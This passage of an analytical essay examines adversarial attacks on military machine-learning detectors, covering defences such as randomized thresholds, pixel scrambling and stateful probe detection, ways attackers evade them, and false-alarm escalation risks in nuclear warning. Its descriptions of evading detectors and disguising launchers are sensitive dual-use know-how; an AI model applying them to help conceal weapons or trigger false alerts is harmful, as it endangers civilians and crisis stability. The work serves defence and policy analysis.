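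These results partly contradict the tests by Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, in which a hardened surrogate did better against both hardened and ordinary targets. In the newer and larger experiment, using a hardened surrogate against an ordinary target lowered the target's error rate by about 49 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. There was almost no drop for one attack, which retrains the surrogate before using it, so the value of knowing whether the target is hardened depends on the attacker's method.

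### Who else secrecy keeps out

Secrecy also keeps out people who might find a model's flaws. Cylance's quick fix, for example, depended on outsiders publishing what they had found. A flaw in a secret military model remains until the owner's testers or the enemy find it.

A parliament may also want to know how often a targeting model mistakes a timber lorry for a missile launcher. It doesn't need the weights or the threshold for that, but even an error rate is useful to a rival. If the imaginary radar model from the first section misses three launchers in ten, anyone hiding a launcher can use that figure as a first estimate of the chance that it will go undetected. Inspectors with security clearance could test the model on site and publish only their verdict. The public would then have to trust the inspectors, and a small cleared team would probably try fewer ways to fool the model than the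 whole research community would.

### A spare model on the shelf

A defender who suspects that someone has stolen his model can replace it. RAND tested a version of this approach, called shelved models. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, puts one into service and keeps the others in reserve. When he learns of a theft, he switches to the next one.

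The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into three parts, trained a small model on each, and attacked the models without inside knowledge. The small models classified 10% to 12% of the attacked pictures correctly, hardly better than guessing, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

A stolen model trained on all the data scored 8%. Shelving therefore gains two to four points after a theft and loses six to eight while the model is still secret, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a theft is above 60% to 80%. That holds even for a defender who notices every theft and replaces the model in time, and a careful spy would leave no sign of the copying. RAND recommends creating many shelved models only where a theft is highly likely.

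RAND's other results suggest that the defender could make a spare more easily by training a second model on all the data but with a different architecture. A thief who used the first model to attack the second would be in roughly the same position as RAND's attacker when he had the data but not the architecture, and that attack left the target at 16%. RAND didn't test this as a defence, and a difference of a few points on such small pictures may not carry over to a real sensor.

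### Scrambled pictures

Shuffling the pixels of every picture in a secret order is closer to using a key. The number of possible orders for the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 picture has 2,640 digits, so nobody will guess the right one. In RAND's test, shuffling weakened even well-informed attacks, because an adversarial pattern is usually easier to disrupt than the model it targets.

The protection lowers accuracy even on pictures that nobody has tampered with. Zhang and colleagues measured a 20% loss. A convolutional network recognises things from small groups of neighbouring pixels, such as the edge of a wheel, and shuffling scatters those pixels. A builder would probably also lose the benefit of starting from a public model, since the features it has learned for detecting edges and textures would be useless.

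Changing the key is also slow, because the model must be retrained from scratch for each new order. Scrambling protects only against patterns designed to fool the software. If a net hides a launcher from the camera, the launcher won't be in the scrambled picture either.

### Indicators that are hard to fake

A defender can also choose indicators that an attacker finds hard to change even when he knows them, which leaves less to protect. A different team from RAND's, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, proposed picking the feature set θ that maximises

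G(θ) + λ × S(θ)

where G is the model's accuracy on ordinary data and S is the average number of changes an attacker must make to get past it. The builder sets λ according to how much accuracy he is willing to give up for security.

The tests used a spam filter that looks for particular words and a detector of malicious PDF files. Attackers had to make more changes to evade either detector than when its features were chosen in the usual way, and accuracy on ordinary data did not fall significantly. For the PDF detector, though, the results varied so much that only a few of the gains against a fully informed attacker were statistically significant. The main drawback was the computing time needed to simulate attacks on every feature set the builder considers.

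Someone altering a PDF can easily add objects, but removing them may break the file. The method mostly chose features that are more common in malicious files than in harmless ones, because an attacker who can only add objects can't lower those counts. Similarly, an army hiding a missile brigade can add civilian lorries to the road but can't do without its own fuel trucks, so a count of fuel trucks is hard to evade. Counting fuel trucks may also help someone who wants to cause a false alarm, since he can send out more of them.

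Secrecy can still be useful when a detector relies on features that are hard to fake. Even with only a surrogate model trained on 500 emails, an attacker who knew which words the spam filter used could get a message past it almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

The same experiments cast some doubt on spreading a model's weight evenly over its indicators, a method that had helped the Drebin malware detector. Zhang, Chan and colleagues trained 200 simple spam filters and found that those with more even weights were no harder to evade. The researchers suggest that evenness is a poor guide to how well a filter resists evasion because it is measured without regard to what ordinary emails look like.

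### A threshold drawn at random

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can stay just below it every time. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, asked what happens if the defender draws the threshold at random instead. The attacker's expected gain from an attack of strength x is then

(1 − D(x)) × gain from x − D(x) × penalty for being caught

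where D(x) is the chance that the threshold is low enough to catch him. The defender chooses the odds so that strong attacks stop being worthwhile.

Suppose an alert harms the air force from the earlier examples as much as 60 flights benefit it. Suppose also that the number of flights reaches 40 on 1% of harmless days, 30 on 4% and 20 on 16%.

| The rival's threshold | Most flights worth making | Harmless days that raise an alert |
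|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 39 | 1% |
| Always 20 | 19 | 16% |
| 20 on 12% of days, 30 on 9%, 40 on 79% | 19 | 3% |

Under the mixed rule, going from 19 flights to 29 brings a 12% chance of an alert, and the expected gain falls from 19 to about 18. The rival holds the air force to 19 flights with a fifth of the false alarms that a fixed threshold of 20 would cause. He can announce the odds, as long as nobody learns the day's threshold in advance.

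Lisý and colleagues report that drawing the threshold at random substantially lowered the defender's expected loss. The best solution can require infinitely many thresholds, but under mild conditions about 120 thresholds come within 5% of it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) also recommends drawing the threshold at random from a range, but its threshold applies to how much the attacker would gain from the observed activity. The paper derives this rule for a detector facing a rational attacker.

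The deterrent depends on how much the attacker fears an alert. If the air force considers an alert only as bad as losing ten flights, 39 flights become the best choice again. A state that will invade the next day may care little about an alert.

The defender also needs enough people to handle the extra alerts. The imaginary radar model raised 100 false alarms a day at a threshold of 0.80 and 2,000 at 0.50. Its reviewers could clear only 150 a day, so even one day at 0.50 would overwhelm them. If the defender applied the lower threshold to a random fortieth of the tiles, the total would be about 148 false alarms a day. A launcher disguised to score 0.60 would then have a one-in-forty chance of raising an alert on each pass, and a 78% chance over 60 passes. These chances are independent because the defender picks the tiles at random again for each pass, unlike chances that depend on the weather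 or the viewing angle.

### Recognising a series of probes

Defenders can also look for the probing itself. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) relies on the fact that an attacker who adjusts a picture step by step sends many nearly identical pictures. A detector that stores earlier inputs can detect this, even if each picture looks harmless alone.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, made the comparison fast enough for millions of pictures. Their system rounds off the pixel values, puts them in one long row and slides a window, usually 20 values wide, along it. It turns the contents of each window into a scrambled number, called a hash, and keeps 50 of these as the picture's fingerprint. If too many of the 50 match those of an earlier picture, it flags the new one. The hashes depend on a secret random value that the defender can change every day, so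 an attacker can know exactly how the system works and still be unable to calculate a fingerprint.

Blacklight caught all the attacks in its tests, most of them after two to six probes. An attack that starts from an unrelated picture took longer to catch, but fewer than 40 probes on average. When the system rejected every probe it flagged, no attack succeeded. Against the 2019 detector, which cleared its memory after each detection, persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

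The discreet attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues designed would probably run into trouble here, because their many tiny steps produce nearly identical pictures.

However, the 2019 paper itself describes a way to evade this kind of detection, called query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each probe, for example by shifting or rotating the picture, so that the detector doesn't connect it with the others. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) cites a published attack that gets past Blacklight and reports another, a modified version of an attack that Blacklight originally caught. None of these systems can detect an attacker who works only on a surrogate.

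### Probes spread over months

All these tests used pictures sent to a classifier over a network. A state probing a rival's satellites would drive a lorry into a clearing, wait several weeks and try again with different netting. Blacklight would probably miss this, because changes in light and angle alter almost every pixel and leave few matching windows of pixels. It might also flag harmless frames from a fixed camera, a problem that *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* raises for stills from security cameras.

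A defender would do better to compare indicators. Blacklight clears its records every day or two to save space, but a defender could keep ten years of them, since 30 indicators recorded daily would come to only about 110,000 numbers. The defender also knows whose aircraft he is watching, whereas an online attacker can hide behind many accounts.

One sign of probing is an unusual number of days close to the threshold. Suppose the number of flights normally comes within three of the threshold on 5% of days. In 60 days the defender would expect three such days, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a thousand if the days are independent. If he watches 300 indicators this way, he will get about one false warning a year. Busy days cluster, for instance during exercises, so he would get more false warnings than that.

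This check would catch a prober who narrows the range by halving and then repeats the last few steps to rule out errors. It would probably miss one who adds a flight a day, since he spends only three or four days near the threshold. It can't catch one who needs only 35 flights and stops there.

It is also less clear how to respond to a physical probe. Li and colleagues reject suspicious pictures, and they decided against sending the attacker misleading answers, partly because such an answer might turn out to be correct. But air defenders can't refuse to look at an aircraft. They can stay silent or deliberately react in the wrong way, much as a cognitive radar can mask its objective, but that would be a terrible mistake if the aircraft were carrying bombs.

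### Settings kept for war

In an older method, radar crews leave some frequencies, pulse patterns or processing methods switched off until a war begins, so that peacetime reconnaissance goes out of date. American doctrine calls these wartime reserve modes. An enemy who has recorded the radar for years, and built his jammers and warning receivers to match, then meets a signal he has never seen. The advantage lasts until he has recorded and analysed it.

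Transmitting in a radar mode reveals it, so crews can rarely practise with reserve modes in the open. Engineers have to rely on simulators and shielded rooms, and may not discover until a war starts that a mode interferes with friendly radios. Allies whose equipment doesn't recognise the signal may mistake it for an enemy's. A machine-learning model trained on echoes from the peacetime mode may also perform worse when a reserve mode produces different-looking echoes.

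A model that analyzes satellite images transmits nothing, so its owner can test a reserve version more freely. The owner can run the reserve and public models on the same images every day and compare their results, and outsiders won't notice as long as nobody acts on the reserve model's alerts. But the comparison covers only peacetime scenes, without smoke, wreckage or an enemy trying hard to hide. Analysts who never act on the reserve model's alerts also won't learn before a war which ones to trust.

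## How much uncertainty remains in an attack on inferred settings

Reconnaissance gives an attacker only estimates of a rival's settings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he wants to hide a missile launcher from a radar model and estimates the model's decision threshold at 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.08. He therefore sees about a two-in-three chance that the true threshold lies between 0.52 and 0.68. To allow for error, he disguises the launcher until it scores 0.50.

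If his errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the launcher scores below the threshold is

Φ((0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.08) = Φ(1.25) = 0.89

where Φ(z) is the share of the curve to the left of a point z standard deviations above its centre. The other 11% comes from residual uncertainty, which is everything he still doesn't know after all his reconnaissance. How much it harms him depends on its source:

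| Situation | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|
| One look by one sensor | 0.89 |
| The model may have changed, so the standard deviation doubles to 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Three sensors have independent thresholds, and any one can raise an alert | 0.72 |
| One sensor looks 20 times with the same unknown threshold | 0.89 |
| One sensor looks 20 times, and its threshold varies independently each time | 0.11 |

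The figure for three sensors assumes that the errors in the attacker's three estimates are independent. If one supplier built all three models and gave them the same threshold, the chance could stay as high as 0.89.

The last two rows differ most, although the attacker knows equally little in both. If the threshold is fixed, a launcher that stays hidden on the first look also stays hidden on the other 19. If the threshold varies, each look adds risk. Few operators change a threshold every day, but the launcher's score also varies with the viewing angle and the weather, which has the same effect because only the gap between score and threshold matters. Most real cases lie between these extremes. If half of the variance comes from a fixed unknown and half from changes between looks, the launcher stays hidden through all 20 looks 47% of the time.

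A wider margin helps a great deal. At a score of 0.40, the launcher would get through 20 independent looks without triggering an alert 88% of the time. This supports the advice of Biggio and colleagues to push the score well below the threshold, if the attacker can add the extra disguise and can tell what his launcher scores.

### A score the attacker can't read

The attacker usually can't tell exactly what score the rival's model will give, because he calculates the score on a surrogate. If the error in that calculation has a standard deviation of 0.08 and is independent of his error about the threshold, his chance of passing a single look falls from 89% to 81%.

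A missing indicator does more damage because it pushes the score in one direction. Suppose the real model also detects the tyre tracks leading into the clearing, and these add 0.15 to the score. The launcher then scores 0.65 and has only a 27% chance of staying hidden. An attacker who sees a one-in-five chance that he has overlooked an indicator of this size should put the launcher's overall chance of staying hidden at 77%. But he has no good way to estimate that one-in-five chance, because watching can't reveal an indicator that never varied, and his standard deviation covers only the uncertainties he thought to include.

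Random checks by human reviewers would add a risk for the attacker that does not depend on the model's score. In RAND's hypothetical system, people look only at positive detections. If analysts also checked a random 1% of all image tiles, and recognised any launcher they saw, they would have an 18% chance of finding this one after it had been imaged 20 times.

### Thirty looks a second

Video gives the defender far more than 20 looks. Zhang and colleagues consider a patch that fools the detector in 99% of frames, a better result than they expect anyone to achieve on a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. If errors in different frames are uncorrelated, the vehicle has a 5% chance of staying hidden for ten seconds. The researchers think a clever program could turn those detections into an accurate track.

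But their assumptions favour the defender. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools one will usually fool the next. If each second of video gives only one independent chance of detection, the detections come 100 seconds apart.

With one false detection per 1,000 frames, a defender who responded to every single-frame detection would get a false alarm every 33 seconds. He might therefore wait for three detections within the same second. Under RAND's assumptions, the disguised vehicle would then give itself away about once every five minutes. That is much longer than 3.3 seconds, but still too short for a vehicle that has to stay hidden all afternoon.

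### Testing the attack

The attacker could reduce his uncertainty by driving the disguised launcher into the open and watching for a reaction. In the example, this test has an 11% chance of triggering the alert he wants to avoid, and it may give the defender an image of the disguise to train on. If the threshold is fixed, seeing no reaction is conclusive only if he would have noticed one. If he would notice only three in ten alerts, one test with no visible reaction raises his confidence from 89% to 92%.

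Testing an attack on a surrogate reveals nothing to the rival, but the test repeats the surrogate's mistakes, as it did for Suciu's attackers. The attacker can't rely on published success rates either. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but failed with some, and suspected that the literature included cherry-picked examples. They also controlled the models they were attacking, which few real attackers do. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also warns that attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions. It says that an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical, if the attacker can get into the network. An intruder who could read the alerts would also have the feedback that an outsider lacks.

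Without such a channel, the attacker may not be able to tell failure from success. A defender who has found a hidden launcher may prefer to keep quiet and watch it until a war starts. Meanwhile the attacker, believing the disguise works, hides the rest of his launchers in the same way. If 50 launchers share one disguise and the threshold is fixed, he has an 89% chance of losing none and an 11% chance of losing all 50, an average loss of about five. Using several different disguises would make the worst outcome less likely, but he would have to develop each one without knowing whether any worked.

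A visible malfunction also does not prove that an attack worked. According to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study made with the office of NATO's chief scientist, complex military AI systems can break down by themselves in ways that are difficult to distinguish from foreign interference. The warning is for defenders, but an attacker watching from outside has the same difficulty. The Atlantic Council also notes that cyberattacks on such systems require prior intelligence about the right datasets and processing centres, and that their effects are hard to assess in real time, which it sees as a source of miscalculation.

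### How long the knowledge lasts

During the Second World War, the Allies and the Axis repeatedly found ways to defeat each other's radars. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a defender must quickly notice when a device no longer works, withdraw it and field a replacement. For AI systems, they estimate days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to distribute it as software, and weeks if personnel need new training. These broad estimates suggest that an attack's useful life depends mainly on how soon the defender notices it. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, but that attacks designed to hide something are especially hard to discover.

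If reviewers recognise a decoy on the day it raises an alert, the defender may have an updated model in service two weeks later. If the radar images a hidden launcher once a day and analysts check 1% of tiles by eye, they would take 100 days on average to notice it, and the defender would then still need time to respond. Knowledge of a model can therefore stay useful much longer when the attacker uses it to hide launchers than when he uses it to create decoys. The attacker also has to pay to replace a disguise once the defender has learned to recognise it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the other side could detect each new version within a few days.

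Defenders also update their models for reasons unrelated to any attack. If these updates happen at random, once every 90 days on average, the attacker's information has a 72% chance of still being current after one month and a 14% chance after six. Old information is still useful if an update only doubles his standard deviation, because his chance of passing one look falls from 89% to 85% after one month and to 76% after six.

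If the defender updates the system by adding an indicator or training it on pictures of the disguise, what the attacker has learned could suddenly become worthless. From outside, the attacker can't tell whether an update has happened or what kind it was.

### The cost of being wrong

Someone hiding a launcher fails if a single look succeeds, and he may lose the launcher and its crew.

Much of the same uncertainty is harmless or even useful to a decoy builder. A decoy that also scores 0.50 against the sensor in the example has only an 11% chance of raising an alert on any one look. If the threshold varies between looks, the decoy has an 89% chance of raising at least one alert over 20 looks. If the threshold is fixed, the chance stays at 11% over all 20 looks, but the builder can make the decoy more realistic or build several kinds, and if it fails, he loses little more than the decoy.

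An attacker needs to know more if he wants the alert to have a particular effect. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin distinguishes two methods. Saturation uses up the rival's resources without producing a specific false decision, while a coherent false picture leads the rival to choose what the attacker wants. The second method resembles what Soviet and Russian theorists call reflexive control. It works best when it confirms what the rival already believes, so the attacker has to learn about the people who use the model, and knowing the exact threshold would help him very little.

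Human reviewers can be easier to mislead than their training suggests. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes an exercise in late 2025 in which experienced planners repeatedly preferred one fabricated video to accurate reports and ordered military action based on it. The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the fake material and sells software to detect it, so the result needs independent confirmation. Still, it suggests that a human reviewer won't necessarily stop a false alarm that fits what they expect.

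A false alarm may also have consequences the attacker didn't intend. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined signals intelligence with open-source data. The article doesn't attribute the mistake to deception, but someone who planted false cargo data only to waste analysts' time could start a similar confrontation between two countries.

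The risk is greater still when the attacker corrupts training data, because the effects are harder to contain than those of a painted lorry. *Year Ahead 2026*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, points out that armed forces and civilian services share and reuse datasets, so poisoned data rarely stays within one military system.

### A probe that looks like preparation for war

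A model that warns of an attack is more dangerous to test than one that searches for launchers. Its indicators are things a state does before a war, so the state has to do some of them to probe it. If an air force flies extra sorties to find the alert threshold, the rival's model receives the same flight count as it would if the air force were preparing to strike.

How seriously the rival takes an alert depends on what he believed beforehand. Suppose an alert is 1,000 times as likely on a day of real preparations as on an ordinary day. If he thinks in calm times that the chance an attack is under way is one in 10,000, the alert raises it to 9%. In a crisis he may start at one in 100, and the same alert raises the chance to 91%. A state probably has the strongest motive to check its knowledge of a warning system during a crisis, when a misjudged probe can do the most harm.

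A more reliable warning system would not necessarily make such a probe safer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear-security organisation, lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's opportunities and new pathways to escalation among its risks (NTI, 2025). Better models should reduce accidental false alarms, but the other side will be much readier to believe an alert that an attacker triggers by mistake. If an alert is 10,000 times as likely on a day of real preparations as on a day without them, it raises the estimated chance of real preparations in a calm period from one in 10,000 to 50%, compared with 9% for the less reliable model's alert.

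Natural false alarms have come close to causing disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight and clouds for missiles and reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The alert registered at the system's highest confidence level, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested.

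Petrov considered whether the attack made sense, which the satellites could not measure. He doubted the warning partly because it showed so few missiles, and a deliberate deceiver might not leave the next officer that clue. Two hundred false missiles would have removed that reason for doubt. His other reason was that the system was new, which would not have applied after years of good service.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation fears that a warning model could fail in a real crisis because no model can train on real data from a nuclear war. Its worst case is a false positive that starts such a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists among the risks inputs designed to distort early-warning analysis, and warns that people who trust a machine too readily may supervise it too little. Neither organisation estimates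 how likely these possibilities are.

The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO deter attackers by keeping its sensitive AI systems opaque to them. An adversary who can't tell whether his attack will work may decide not to try it, as the launcher example suggests. But an adversary who doesn't know what triggers an alert may also trigger one by accident, during an exercise or an evacuation. A defender could reduce that danger by telling his rival which activities alarm him, though that would help the rival hide them.

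### How far a human decision-maker helps

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but that AI could still make people more likely to choose war, in ways that include miscalculation and the speed of machines. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on military systems that recommend actions to commanders, likewise considers unintended escalation possible even when a human remains formally in control.

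David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in IEEE Spectrum that most of the tricks that mislead image classifiers hardly affect people, so keeping a person in the loop is a good safeguard wherever that person can look at the evidence. But surveillance systems collect too much for anyone to look through. Some also do part of the analysis on the sensor and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when somebody asks for it. Even if it does, there may be no time to study it. Danks therefore worries more about attacks that corrupt a decision-maker's understanding of the world than about attacks on the systems that make decisions.

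He considers requiring every model to produce an explanation of its conclusions that is detailed enough for a person to recognise an attack. This would rule out models that can't do this, and he thinks it might limit performance. For a warning system that can issue an alert only a few times a year, some loss of performance may be acceptable in exchange for evidence that an officer can check in minutes.

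### The case that the risk is an old one

Much of this could have happened without AI. Cuban fighters chased PALLADIUM's ghost aircraft, and Soviet satellites mistook sunlight for missiles without using a neural network. The Atlantic Council concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. It argues that escalation depends on the choice of target, physical damage and casualties, and that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold.

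Its conclusion draws partly on a closed workshop in Washington, where experts discussed a fictional attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones. They tended to choose diplomacy and electronic warfare as first responses. They thought a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics was the least likely response and the most escalatory.

The workshop is reasonable evidence about how experts would respond to a visible attack with physical effects. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a deceived warning system, because the defender then has no effects on the ground to judge yet and is reacting to damage he expects but that may never come.

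RAND's work on radar gives the sceptics firmer support. Zhang and colleagues found that an emitter that can place false objects in a radar picture would exploit the way radar works, whether or not the radar uses AI. Apart from attacks from inside the defender's network, they saw no weakness specific to the recognition software that an enemy would be likely to use in the field. If that holds for other sensors, the danger of a false alarm depends mostly on the sensor and the people using it, as it did in 1983.

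Danks anticipates the objection that intelligence has always been open to deception. He answers that no ordinary trick would make an intelligence officer see a turtle as a rifle, a mistake researchers have induced in an image classifier. His position and the Atlantic Council's are closer than they seem, because the Council accepts that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for error and miscalculation, and Danks does not claim that deception is new.

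His point matters most for an attacker working from inferred settings. A human observer who isn't fooled by a plywood tank usually sees plywood, but when a calculated pattern fails, the model may neither recognise the real object nor make the intended mistake. RAND's patches, for example, made two detectors count one Jeep as two objects. An attacker who wants a fuel lorry to pass for a bus may instead make it appear as a missile launcher on the rival's screen, and without a feedback channel he will learn of it only from the rival's response.
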